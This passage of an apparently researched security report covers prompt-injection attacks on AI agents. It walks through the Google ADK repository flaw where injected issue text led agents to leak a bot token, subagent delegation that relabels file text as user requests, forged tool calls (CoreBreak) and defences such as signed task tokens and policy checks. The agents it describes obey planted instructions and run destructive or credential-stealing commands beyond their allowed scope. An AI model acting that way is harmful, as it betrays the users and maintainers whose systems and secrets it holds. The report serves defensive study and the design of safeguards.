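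"Public" and "restricted" describe who was meant to start each agent, but don't reliably indicate which credentials it had. DevVaibhav07, an outside contributor who examined the workflows in June 2026, pointed out that the workflows running the public sorting agents also had adk-bot's token and the Google keys. The agent that sorted pull requests couldn't do much with these credentials, because its only tools were for reading a pull request, adding a label and posting a comment. But a single comment was enough to start an agent with more tools.

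The two agents on the issue route were even less separated. Google's *ADK Issue Resolution Orchestrator*, a set of instructions for agents in the repository, separates read-only analysis from fixing an issue, but both workflows ran the same script and had the same token. So an attacker may not have needed the second agent to steal the token.

### From a pull request to a false review

Lisichkin tested the pull-request route in a replica of the repository, using one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. At first the sorting agent ignored his injected text, because it had instructions to check contributions against the project's guidelines. He then rewrote the text so that posting the comment looked like a normal step under those guidelines. The agent posted the comment, which started the restricted agent.

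The maintainers meant the restricted agent to use only a set of GitHub functions, but they left out the setting that limits its other tools. As a result, it could also run shell commands and read the temporary token from its environment. The token gave permission to edit other people's comments, submit reviews as GitHub's automation account and dismiss review requests, but not to change the project's code.

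With these powers, an attacker could make it look as though a maintainer had requested an automated review of a malicious pull request and the review had found nothing wrong. Lisichkin staged this using his own accounts for both the maintainer and the colleague who asked for the review. A real maintainer would still have had to merge the change, and Lisichkin didn't test whether one would have been fooled.

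### From an issue to adk-bot's token

The issue route was more serious. It used two workflows that Google added shortly after Lisichkin found the first flaw. An attacker would open an issue with injected text that made the analysing agent respond with the command that starts the fixing agent. The fixing agent would then read the same issue, including the title, description and all the comments, so the attacker could put instructions for both agents there.

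Google had restricted the fixing agent to commands that begin with the name of Git or GitHub's command-line client. But Git can start other programs, and nothing limited which files the agent could write, so the agent could write a program and have Git run it. Lisichkin recorded a video in which an injected issue led to the theft of adk-bot's token.

The permissions of adk-bot's token aren't public, so it is uncertain what an attacker could have done with it. The workflow declared write access to the repository's code, but according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026), this setting applied only to the built-in token, which the job didn't use. Lisichkin says he couldn't tell whether adk-bot's token allowed changes to the main version of the code, although his timeline calls it "broadly scoped".

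Google told him that the cloud key gave access to its Vertex AI service in a project used only for managing GitHub, and that any code would have gone through an internal import and review before reaching the codebase. These limits make a poisoned ADK release less likely, but they wouldn't have protected the credentials, which an attacker could have copied before anyone reviewed a change. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a separate case in which an injected issue on Google's Gemini command-line tool led to editing rights over an entire Google Cloud project.

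### Why the author check passed

The ADK workflow checked whether the comment's author was an owner, member or collaborator. adk-bot was a collaborator, so it correctly passed the check. Nobody had stolen the account or altered the comment before it reached the workflow. Flutter's extra condition, that the author have an ordinary user account, would not have blocked the comment, because adk-bot had one.

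The check identified the account that posted the command but not where the decision to post it came from. The maintainers evidently assumed that these were the same, which is reasonable when a person types the comment. The assumption fails for an agent that reads text from strangers. Anyone who could manipulate adk-bot could use its role, which made it a confused deputy.

A reliable check would have established that a maintainer chose to start this agent on this issue. The easiest partial fix was to reject commands from adk-bot. Flutter's file already excludes one automated account by name. A list of blocked accounts protects a project only until someone adds another agent and forgets to update the list, so a list of the people who may give commands is safer.

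Both routes would also have failed if the public agents had posted their comments with GitHub's built-in token, because comments posted with that token don't start workflows. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own narrowly limited identities instead of user accounts. Two weeks after he published, Google gave similar advice for agents built with ADK. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) reports that the company recommends a separate service account for each agent and fixed checks outside the model.

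Separate accounts don't help if a maintainer's own coding agent posts under the maintainer's login, because an injected instruction could make the agent post a comment that looks exactly like one the maintainer typed. Pillar's broader recommendation, that untrusted text shouldn't be able to generate the authorization signal, also covers this case. Requiring the maintainer to confirm with a physical security key instead of a comment would satisfy it.

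DevVaibhav07 proposed a different fix on 5 June, after opening an issue and a discussion from an account with no role in the project and finding that both started agents. The proposal would have applied the existing author check to three of the public workflows, so that a stranger's post no longer started them. This would have closed the direct route, but it would also have stopped the agents from responding immediately to the outsiders they were meant to help. It left scheduled runs unchanged, so an agent that sorts issues on a schedule may still read what strangers have written.

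### Reports, repair and known harm

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Lisichkin reports the pull-request route to Google |
| 5 June | He reports the issue route |
| 9 June | Date on Google's patch removing three workflows |
| 2 July | Pillar confirms that the affected workflows are gone |
| 9 July | Google says it has hardened the repository against the pull-request route |
| 21 July | Google confirms that it has fixed the issue route |
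| 3 August | Pillar publishes both findings |

Google deleted the three workflows that analysed issues, fixed issues and analysed pull requests, saying that they processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. The workflows may have stayed active after the date on the patch, because that date shows when someone wrote the patch and it may have taken effect later. The Hacker News found none of the three files in the repository on 4 August. Neither The Hacker News nor Lisichkin describes how Google hardened the older workflows on the pull-request route.

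Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because an attacker would have had to deceive a maintainer into merging the change, but it credited Lisichkin publicly. It hadn't decided on the second report when he published.

The Hacker News found no evidence of an attack in the wild or of a compromised ADK release, though Google had not answered its question about evidence of exploitation when the article appeared. The flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK package that developers install. Before Lisichkin's report, another researcher had made the real sorting agent repeat a marker phrase, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of further injection attempts by others.

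### Was it the first case of its kind?

Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of an attacker using one agent to exploit another in production. He doesn't compare it with earlier cases, and Pillar has a commercial interest in the claim.

Researchers had shown the general effect before. *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues that SoylentNews reported on in March 2026, tested interacting agents for two weeks and found that some passed potentially destructive instructions to others. The study used a system set up for the experiment, so it doesn't contradict Lisichkin's narrower claim about production.

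It is harder to reconcile with an earlier finding about ServiceNow, a widely used business platform. In November 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed that ServiceNow agents could recruit one another by default. Text planted in a record could lead a harmless agent to call on a more powerful one, which then acted with the permissions of the user who had started the first. Lisichkin's finding concerned a particular live repository rather than a product's default settings.

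That difference is smaller than it looks because Lisichkin tested the pull-request route in a replica. He doesn't specify where he tested the issue route, and Pillar had not answered The Hacker News's question about this when its article was published. His finding is well documented as a flaw in a live project, but calling it the "first" is accurate only under a narrow definition.

### Automatic triggers and human approval

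Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* explains that the company began using agents to sort issues and review pull requests on its Gemini command-line tool because it was receiving a very large number of requests and contributions. When a project has few maintainers, a newcomer can wait days over a missing form.

DevVaibhav07's proposal is a small example of the gain. The sorting agent replied on the day he submitted it, pointing out an unsigned contributor agreement and a missing test plan, and he dealt with both that day. This saved the maintainers some correspondence, but the proposal was still waiting for one of them to review it on 17 June.

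Requiring approval would be most disruptive if it applied to every reply the public agent gives to strangers. Requiring it before the fixing agent runs would disrupt almost nothing, because the design already called for a maintainer to start each fix. It would have blocked only automatic starts, which Google never intended to allow. The public agent could have kept answering strangers immediately, provided it had no credentials worth stealing.

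The approval also has to come before the fixing agent runs. The maintainer who merges a change may protect the code, but by then the agent has already run with adk-bot's token and the cloud key. The approval also can't be another comment under the same author check. In Flutter's workflow, any account that passes the check can use an "approve" command to start a job with write access to the code. There is no evidence that Flutter has a public agent with such an account, but if it had one, an attacker could try to make that agent give the approval.

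A person can also approve a harmful request, especially after dozens of harmless ones. Lisichkin's test included a false review trail designed to exploit that habit. A maintainer who reviews a few privileged runs a week is more likely to read each request than one who has to approve every label, which is another reason to require approval only for agents that can do damage.

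## Delegated tasks and forged tool calls: origin not checked

In Google's ADK repository, a stranger's request passed the author check because a trusted account had posted it. Even within one program, an agent can lose track of a request's origin when it hands work to a subagent or saves it for later. The program can also lose track of where a tool call came from, and run a call that no model made. Researchers demonstrated both failures in August 2026.

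### Three levels of instruction

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that supplies tools and assembles the text the model reads before each step. The harness marks each part of that text with its source. Developers train models to follow instructions marked as coming from the system or the user, and to distrust instructions in tool output.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, group these marks into three levels:

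| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Material that a tool returns | The contents of a file the agent has opened |
| User | The user's messages, and tasks presented as the user's | A request to run the tests |
| System | Instructions that rank above ordinary user messages | The standing instructions of a custom subagent |

A text's level depends on how it enters the agent, not on where it is stored. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatically loads a project file called AGENTS.md at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system level. The same text would be at the tool level if an agent opened it as an ordinary file.

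In the study's notation, the levels are ordered tool < user < system. *P(c)* is the level at which a piece of text *c* first enters the agent, and it never changes. The harness assigns *c* a level again each time it assembles text for a model. *Pₖ(c)* is the level after *k* such steps, and an escalation has occurred when *Pₖ(c)* > *P(c)*.

He et al. call this "instruction privilege escalation". Unlike ordinary privilege escalation, it doesn't require access to any new file or tool, because the text gains influence over a model that may already have all the access an attacker wants.

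### How a file becomes a user request

Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to set up a project she downloaded, and Bob wrote its setup notes. The agent opens the notes, so Bob's text enters at the tool level. The notes list a script to run and suggest leaving such steps to a subagent. The agent agrees and passes on the command. The harness then starts a new conversation for the subagent and inserts the command as a user message. To the subagent, the command looks like a request from Alice, and it has no record that the idea came from Bob's file.

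A scheduled task can have the same effect without a subagent. The agent saves a prompt and a time, and the harness delivers the prompt as a user message at that time. The delay makes the attack harder to trace, because days may have passed since the agent read the file that led it to schedule the task. Some agents can also store a goal, which the harness keeps sending to the model as a user message until the agent achieves it or gives up.

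The harness loads a custom subagent's standing instructions from a configuration file and places them at the system level. If Bob's script installs such a file, his text outranks Alice's ordinary requests whenever that subagent runs. The file remains after the conversation ends, so its effect lasts longer than that of a single delegated task.

He et al. illustrate the effect of delegation with Codex and a server program with an obvious backdoor. When the main agent read a file containing an instruction to start the server, it inspected the program and refused. When it delegated the same instruction to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

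### Six agents and 13 objectives

The main experiment covered six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. Each ran with a different model, including Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The user always made the harmless request to configure and start a small to-do application. The attacker controlled only files in the project and had no access to the user, the harness or the models.

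The 13 objectives included stealing a service's secret key, redirecting the developer's Git traffic, deleting a database and opening a remote command line. The attack programs were plain Python that the models could have read. He et al. allowed up to ten attempts per objective. They ran all six agents without restrictions on their actions, and ran three of them again with a second model reviewing each action, for nine configurations in total.

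For comparison, they first tried three known attacks that left the malicious instruction at the tool level. Without review, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three. Qwen Code and OpenCode each carried out one objective under one of the attacks, and Gemini CLI carried out three to seven, depending on the attack.

The attacker achieved all 13 objectives through delegation in every configuration. The attacker also achieved all 13 through scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and through a stored goal in Codex.

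### What the success rates count

The study's headline rate for escalation to the user level is 97.3%, averaged over the nine configurations. It covers only runs in which the malicious task had already reached the user level, not those in which the main agent refused to delegate it. The researchers stopped trying an objective once an attack had succeeded, so the figure is based on only about 120 escalated runs, 117 of them successful.

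The success rate over all attempts ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code without review to 100% for Codex. The average over the nine configurations was about 65%, which is a better estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds when one agent opens one malicious project. Even the lowest rate would be enough for an attacker whose project many developers download.

Escalation to the system level succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average. The attack had two stages, and this rate covers only the second. Its denominator therefore differs from that of the user-level rate, so the lower figure doesn't show that system-level escalation was less effective.

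In the first stage, the attacker used delegation to install a custom subagent. This succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code and in all trials on Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. In the second stage, the user asked the agent to start the to-do application, and the planted subagent altered the application so that starting it also launched the attack. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a combined rate of about 35% for Claude Code with review.

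The 80.3% figure also applies only to a version in which the subagent's instructions referred to a separate script. When the instructions described the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and never on Claude Code. Putting instructions at the system level therefore didn't make every model obey them. The attack succeeded everywhere only when the model could follow its instructions without reading the harmful part.

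### Is the label responsible?

He and colleagues attribute the effect of delegation to the change of level, but their experiment doesn't fully rule out another explanation, that the subagent knew less. In the Codex example, the main agent had inspected the server program before it refused, while the subagent received a short command and ran it at once. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving a subagent the same short command marked as text from a file, but the study has no such test.

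A Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted the application's database, then warned of the deletion and asked whether the user had intended it. This case fits either explanation. Three of the agents offer automatic permission review, which failed to stop the attack on any of them. In some cases the reviewing model mistook the relabelled task for the user's consent, which supports the researchers' explanation.

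The researchers also distinguish their attack from prompt injection, because the subagent receives a real user message and not text that imitates one. This distinction applies only to the second step. In the first, the main agent must follow a suggestion in Bob's notes, which is an ordinary prompt injection. The suggestion works more often than a direct instruction to run malicious code, probably because delegating a setup step is normal for a coding agent.

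The study doesn't test a fix. The harness could keep each text's original level when it copies the text into a new conversation. This is simple for an exact copy, but an agent usually writes the subagent's task in its own words, combining Alice's request with what it has read. The harness could treat everything the agent writes after opening an outside file as tool-level text. But coding agents open files before almost every task, so subagents would then treat most legitimate tasks as untrusted.

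A label that identifies the sender as another agent is less disruptive. Anthropic uses one for messages between members of an agent team, but in the experiment the delegated tasks reached Claude Code's subagents as user messages. Such a label would at least correct the false impression that Alice wrote the task, though it wouldn't tell the subagent which parts came from her and which from Bob.

### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model made

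In the attacks on coding agents, a model decided to run each harmful command. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, found ways to run an agent's tools without the model deciding to use them. They presented their findings, under the name CoreBreak, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

Normally, the software around a model sends it the conversation and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured data that names a tool and its arguments, and the software runs the tool. As The Hacker News (2026) explained, the affected products accepted correctly formatted data, or a request from a process that looked right, without checking that the model had made the call. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its training, its instructions and the filters around it had no effect.

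The flaws had different preconditions, which affect how serious each one was:

| Software | What an attacker needed first | CVSS 4.0 score | Repair in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, managed harness | A valid login to the service | 8.6 | On Amazon's servers, by 31 July |
| Google ADK for Python | A way to add or change events in an agent's session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
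| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox, on Linux, during a session with at least one tool outside the sandbox | 6.3 | Versions 1.0.29 (Codex) and 1.0.28 (OpenCode), 10 July |

In every case, the attacker could use only the tools the agent already had. Ingber and Ivgi gave the vendors working demonstrations but didn't publish them. The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

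### Amazon: a tool call in the last message

AgentCore is a service for running agents. A customer's program sends it a conversation, which the agent continues. If the last message contained a tool call, AgentCore ran the tool directly, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026).

Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds but has instructions to refuse large ones. Bob has a login that lets him send the agent structured messages. If he asked for a large refund, the model would refuse. With this flaw, he could have written the refund call himself and chosen the amount, bypassing the model's instructions. A limit inside the refund tool would still have stopped him.

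AWS now rejects a tool call in the last message of a request. Banning tool calls anywhere in the conversation would have broken legitimate programs. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a customer's program can run some tools itself and then send back the model's tool call followed by the result, so the call is not the last message.

The repair doesn't cover Strands, the open-source toolkit that the researchers say AWS used to build the AgentCore harness. On 5 August, the Python version of Strands still skipped the model when the latest message contained a tool call. In April, a contributor had proposed removing this shortcut, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. AWS told Ingber and Ivgi that customers were responsible for this behaviour, and it added a warning to the documentation.

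Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that an agent treats its message history as trusted, so developers should build it only from data their own application controls. This is reasonable for a paused agent that must resume with a tool call it made earlier. But just above the shortcut, The Hacker News found a narrower piece of code that restores a call the agent stored before an interruption. This suggests that at least some agents could resume without accepting whatever call is last.

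The warning applies to task queues, which the documentation mentions as a possible source of untrusted history. If a worker loads its conversation from a queue, anyone who can write to that queue may be able to choose a tool and its arguments. Developers who must accept such data can remove tool calls from the end of the history, but removing one message may leave another tool call at the end, so the program has to repeat the check. Even then, an attacker could put a false tool result elsewhere in the history to mislead the model.

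### Google: an approval for a different action

ADK lets a developer require a person's confirmation before an agent uses a sensitive tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes how an attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge that confirmation. ADK did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the arguments matched the original call in the history.

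Before version 2.5.0, as trackr.live points out, an approval record could not by itself prove that the agent had carried out the action a person approved. If Alice's agent had asked her to approve a $50 payment, an attacker with access to the history could in principle have forged an approval for a $5,000 payment. Version 2.5.0 compares the confirmation with the recorded call.

The same release fixed a second flaw, in a newer, off-by-default feature for resuming interrupted work. ADK had accepted tool calls inside user messages and could run them without the model. This flaw is closer to Amazon's than to the forged approvals. It has no CVE number of its own, so an operator who relied on the CVE record would learn only of the first flaw. Both flaws were in the package that developers install, unlike those in ADK's own repository.

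Google assumed that the attacker needs no account when it gave the score of 9.3, but that depends on the application. An attacker might reach the session history of a public chat service without logging in, but would have to break into an application that keeps its history in a private database.

### Vercel: a file path as proof of identity

Vercel's packages run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. A relay lets the agent use selected tools on the host, the machine outside the sandbox. These tools might look up secrets, publish a new version of a website or control cloud services.

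The relay identified the agent's helper program by checking whether the requesting process's command line contained the path of an approved script. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious software package, could pass this check and use the host's tools, which made the relay a confused deputy.

Vercel removed the path check. The relay now accepts a request only if the software has observed the model making that call, with the same tool name and input. Each authorization works once and expires quickly, so code in the sandbox can't reuse an old one.

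Errors in the public records could have confused operators. The NVD entry for the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package in its description. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026), a copy of the record for the OpenCode flaw, lists 1.0.28 as the fixed version but every version before 1.0.29 as affected. The first error could lead an operator to overlook a vulnerable package, while the second would only cause a false alarm.

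Vercel's fix verifies that a model made a tool call, but not whose instruction prompted it. It would not stop the delegation attack that He and colleagues studied, because the subagent's model did request the harmful command. An investigator would find a genuine tool call made in response to an apparent user message, and would still have to trace that message to Bob's file.

### Injection between agents: 2025 and 2026

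*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker's text could gain credibility by passing through an agent. The researchers tested five orchestrators from three agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT). In their main test, a user asked the agents to look at a web page, which led them to download a file containing malicious code.

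The attacker's text was a false error message claiming that the file had to be run before anyone could view it. The agent that opened the file passed the message to the orchestrator as an ordinary report on its work. The orchestrator told another agent to run the file to solve the apparent problem. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies because the agents make the attacker's request look like the output of a trusted agent.

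With GPT-4o, the malicious code ran in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. When a user asked GPT-4o directly to run such code, it never did. Older prompt-injection attacks succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the orchestrators where the researchers tried them. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program, but another agent wrote one with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

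With GPT-4o, MetaGPT ran the code in 90% of attempts when the attack began on a web page, but in only 8% when it began in a local file. The models are old by now, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Paul and Nandy (2026) reported lower rates in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which tested one system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Injection through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, and injection that manipulated the orchestrator's decisions succeeded in 28%. They ran 50 attack texts for each method on three models from 2024, and each percentage is the highest rate among those models.

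| Study and route | Rate | What counts as success | Which runs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, user level | 97.3% | The attacker achieves a specific harmful objective | Only runs in which the task has already reached the user level |
| He and colleagues, system level | 80.3% | The same | Every attempt after installation of the malicious subagent |
| Triedman and colleagues, web page | 58–90% | Malicious code runs | Every attempt with GPT-4o |
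| Paul and Nandy, between agents | 31% | An agent acts outside its permitted scope | Every attempt, using the highest rate among three models |
| Paul and Nandy, through the orchestrator | 28% | The same | The same |

Paul and Nandy used a different success criterion, attack texts, agents and system prompts from the other studies, so these figures can't be used to determine whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026, or which route is the most dangerous. Their rates are lower even though their criterion should be easier to meet, since an agent can act outside its scope without running malicious code.

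Comparisons within each study are more useful. In two of the studies, text that passed through another agent did more harm than text that tried to command an agent directly. But Paul and Nandy found that injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, more often than injection between agents. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Paul and Nandy used different attacks for each route.

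They also tested a defence against lost provenance. Each message carried a digital signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it, and agents set aside unsigned messages. Injection between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature stops an outsider from inventing a message, but an agent that has absorbed an injected instruction can still sign its own output. The paper doesn't explain how the system recognised such messages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the signatures rather than the record of contributors.

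## Access control: signed task tokens and enforced permissions

Paul and Nandy's signatures showed which agent had sent a message, but not whether that agent had the right to request the work. To check this, developers can give each task a signed token that permits one specific action, or have a program outside the agents compare every action with fixed rules. Either way, they first have to decide how much authority a task should have.

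### Delegation may only narrow authority

A task should never gain authority as it passes from one agent to another. To follow this rule, a worker uses only the permissions that the original requester and the delegating agent both have and that the task needs. In set notation:

*E* = *R* ∩ *D* ∩ *T*

*R* is the set of actions the requester may take, *D* the set the delegating agent may take, and *T* the set the task requires. *E*, the effective permissions, contains only the actions in all three sets. If the task passes through several agents, the formula has one *D* for each. An extra set can remove actions from *E* but can't add any, so a longer chain doesn't give anyone more authority.

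Suppose Alice asks an orchestrator to have a subagent read the bug reports and draft a fix:

| Action | Alice (*R*) | Orchestrator (*D*) | Task (*T*) | Subagent (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bug reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to a draft branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the customer file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a release | Yes | No | No | No |

If Bob submits the same task and may only read bug reports, the subagent can read them for him but can't write the draft.

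Each set prevents a different error. Without *R*, Bob could have the subagent open files he isn't allowed to open, which is the confused deputy problem. Without *D*, an orchestrator that isn't allowed to publish could have a subagent publish in Alice's name. Without *T*, an instruction hidden in a bug report could make the subagent use any permission that Alice and the orchestrator share.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops open identity software for agents, applies the same rule to what a caller declares about its request. If an orchestrator declares that its request is to restart one service, the receiving agent can refuse anything beyond that. But the declaration must not add permissions, or a caller could gain authority by claiming it.

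*T* is the hardest set to determine, because people usually describe tasks in ordinary prose. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, but acknowledges that this minimum is often unknown in advance. A developer could ask a language model to work it out, but an attacker might then manipulate that model too. A fixed list of permissions for each type of task is cruder but harder to manipulate.

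The formula also depends on a correct record of the requester. In Google's ADK repository, the recorded requester would have been adk-bot, so the calculation would have started from a collaborator's permissions instead of a stranger's.

Some programs also need authority that their callers lack. Hardy's compiler had to write usage statistics to a directory that its users couldn't change, and strictly limiting it to the permissions it shared with its caller would have prevented that. Such a program can keep a separate permission for its own bookkeeping, as long as a caller can't choose what the program writes or where.

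### A task token, field by field

The worker may start long after the submitter has disconnected, so the decision about permissions has to reach it unaltered. An issuer, preferably a program outside the agents, can record the decision in a token that stays with the task. Suppose Alice approves the publication of release 4.2 of her software:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task 318 | Use of the token for another task |
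| Action | Publish | Use of a different tool |
| Digest of the arguments | Digest of "release 4.2, public site" | Changes to the details |
| Intended worker | release-worker | Use by another agent |
| Expiry | 14:10 | Use after Alice's approval has gone stale |
| One-time number | 90127 | A second use |

The task field also lets a checker look up the authorization context.

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from data of any length. Even a one-character change produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The issuer and the checker must write the arguments in exactly the same form, because an extra space would change the digest. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* addresses this problem for Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe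 themselves, by requiring agents to put the fields in a standard order and remove unnecessary spaces before signing.

The issuer then signs the token. HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code, does this with a secret key:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here *m* is the token's contents, *H* the hash function and *K* the key, padded to the length of the blocks that *H* processes. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The constants ipad and opad turn *K* into two different keys. The inner hash combines the first key with the token, and the outer hash combines the second key with the result. A single hash of *K* ‖ *m* would be weaker because, with SHA-256, an attacker who had one signed token could add text to its end and compute a valid signature for the longer version without knowing *K*.

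The checker repeats the calculation with its own copy of *K* and compares the results. This is fast and simple, but anyone who can check a token can also issue one. If every worker has *K*, an attacker who takes over one worker can sign tokens for all of them. Developers can avoid this by giving *K* only to the issuer and to a checker that sits in front of the tools. They can also use public-key signatures, which let a checker verify tokens without being able to create them.

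AGNTCY has sketched a fuller token as an illustration, but it didn't issue such tokens as of August 2026. The token names the person the agents are acting for and each agent in the chain, and it works only for a worker that can prove it holds a certain key. It permits restarting one named service and has no digest of the exact arguments.

### An altered argument, a second use and the wrong worker

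Task 318 is in the queue with Alice's token, and a checker verifies every field before the publishing tool runs. Bob can write to the queue but doesn't have *K*.

Bob first changes "release 4.2" to "release 4.3", a version nobody has tested. The checker computes the digest of the arguments it received, finds that it doesn't match the one in the token, and refuses the request. Bob could replace the digest in the token, but then the signature would no longer match, and he can't compute a new signature.

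Next, Bob's own worker claims the task at 14:01 and presents the token unaltered. The checker compares the name in the token with the identity the worker proved when it connected, finds that they differ, and rejects the request. It can't rely on a name in the body of the request, because Bob's worker could write "release-worker" there. This check would also have stopped the intruder who completed another agent's task in AgenticMail.

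The right worker publishes the release at 14:03, and the checker records number 90127 as used. At 14:06 Bob sends a copy of the whole request through a route that lets him impersonate release-worker. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, but the checker finds its number already recorded and refuses the request. The checker has to look up and record the number in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both be accepted. The token expires at 14:10, so the checker can delete the number after that.

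Vercel's repaired relay works similarly. Signed task tokens protect individual tasks, but detecting removed or reordered tasks requires sequence numbers across the whole queue.

None of these checks determines whether anyone should publish release 4.2. If an attacker had manipulated the orchestrator into requesting 4.3, an issuer that didn't vet the request could have signed a valid token for it.

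### A four-agent experiment

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the agent that approves tasks is itself compromised. Their system had four parts:

- The Supervisor passed each task to the others in a fixed order, without using a language model.
- The Researcher retrieved and summarized information.
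- The Validator reviewed the task and approved or blocked it.
- The Executor carried out approved actions on a database with the headers of 1,000 emails from Enron, the failed energy company.

Before it acted, the Executor could require a single-use token, tied to the task and signed with HMAC. It could also require permission from a "policy oracle", a separate program that checked whether the rules allowed the action, regardless of what the Validator had approved.

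The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each task three times with different random seeds. This gave 180 trials for each combination of attack and protection, 108 with safe tasks and 72 with unsafe ones. The Researcher and the Validator used the same model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

In the first attack, which the study calls memory poisoning, a malicious routine took the Validator's place and forged an approval for every task. It also had the signing key, so it could produce a valid token. In the second, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that someone had already approved the task. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary with no information about where the claim came from.

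| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks that ran | Safe tasks blocked (95% interval) | Unsafe tasks whose review was bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 59.3% (52.7–65.8%) | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 49.1% (28.1–70.0%) | 0% |

The last column is what Safin and colleagues call the Judgment Bypass Rate. It separates defeating the reviewer from causing harm, which a single success rate would combine. Under memory poisoning with the checks on, the attacker defeated the reviewer every time but caused no harm.

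The 100% bypass rate was certain in advance, because the malicious routine never used the model. The three seeds add little to the first two rows, since neither the forged approval nor the policy decision involved chance. The hijacking rows provide no evidence that the checks work, because the Validator stopped every unsafe task without them.

Hijacking did a different kind of harm, because the false approval made the Validator so suspicious that it blocked about half of the safe tasks. It blocked fewer of them with the checks on, but Safin and colleagues attribute this to variation in the model's judgments, since the checks could only block more tasks. The intervals overlap, and they consider them imprecise because each is calculated from three averages.

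### Which check stopped the attack

The study describes increasingly powerful attackers, up to one who holds the signing key, to distinguish real guarantees from defenses that work only because the attacker lacks a credential. A system tested only against attackers without the key may look secure until someone steals the key.

To find out which check mattered, the researchers repeated memory poisoning with neither check, each one alone, and both. The token check alone gave the same results as no protection, and the policy oracle alone did as well as both checks together. The signature therefore contributed nothing against an attacker with the key. This comparison used one seed and 60 trials per condition, so it has no intervals, but the result follows from the design because anyone with the key can sign anything.

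Developers still have reason to use tokens, because an attacker without the key shouldn't be able to forge one, move it to another task or use it twice. The experiment didn't measure these benefits. Safin and colleagues planned to test successive attackers, but they write in their conclusion that they evaluated only the strongest one and leave the weaker ones to future work.

The main version of the policy oracle had a perfect record because it couldn't be wrong: it took its answers from the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used to score the trials. They therefore wrote a second policy by hand, without using the labels, that listed actions and the resources each could touch. It also let no unsafe task run, but 46.3% of safe tasks still failed under hijacking (interval 32.1–60.5%), about as many as before.

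This second policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks using only the action and its resources. The same group wrote the tasks and the policies, however, and real work is often less clear-cut. For example, sending an invoice to a customer and sending it to a thief can involve the same action and file.

To block fewer safe tasks, the researchers added an Observer. This was a further call to the same model, which removed false claims of approval from the summary before the Validator read it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator also approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the checks at the Executor stopped them all. Safin and colleagues treat the Observer as a way to keep useful work going, not as a security measure. The false claims of approval in their test were conspicuous, and a subtler attacker might get past the Observer.

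### Rules on where information flows

A policy that checks only the final action can't account for the steps that led to it. SEAgent, a framework built by Ji and colleagues, checks both. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and the agents can't change it.

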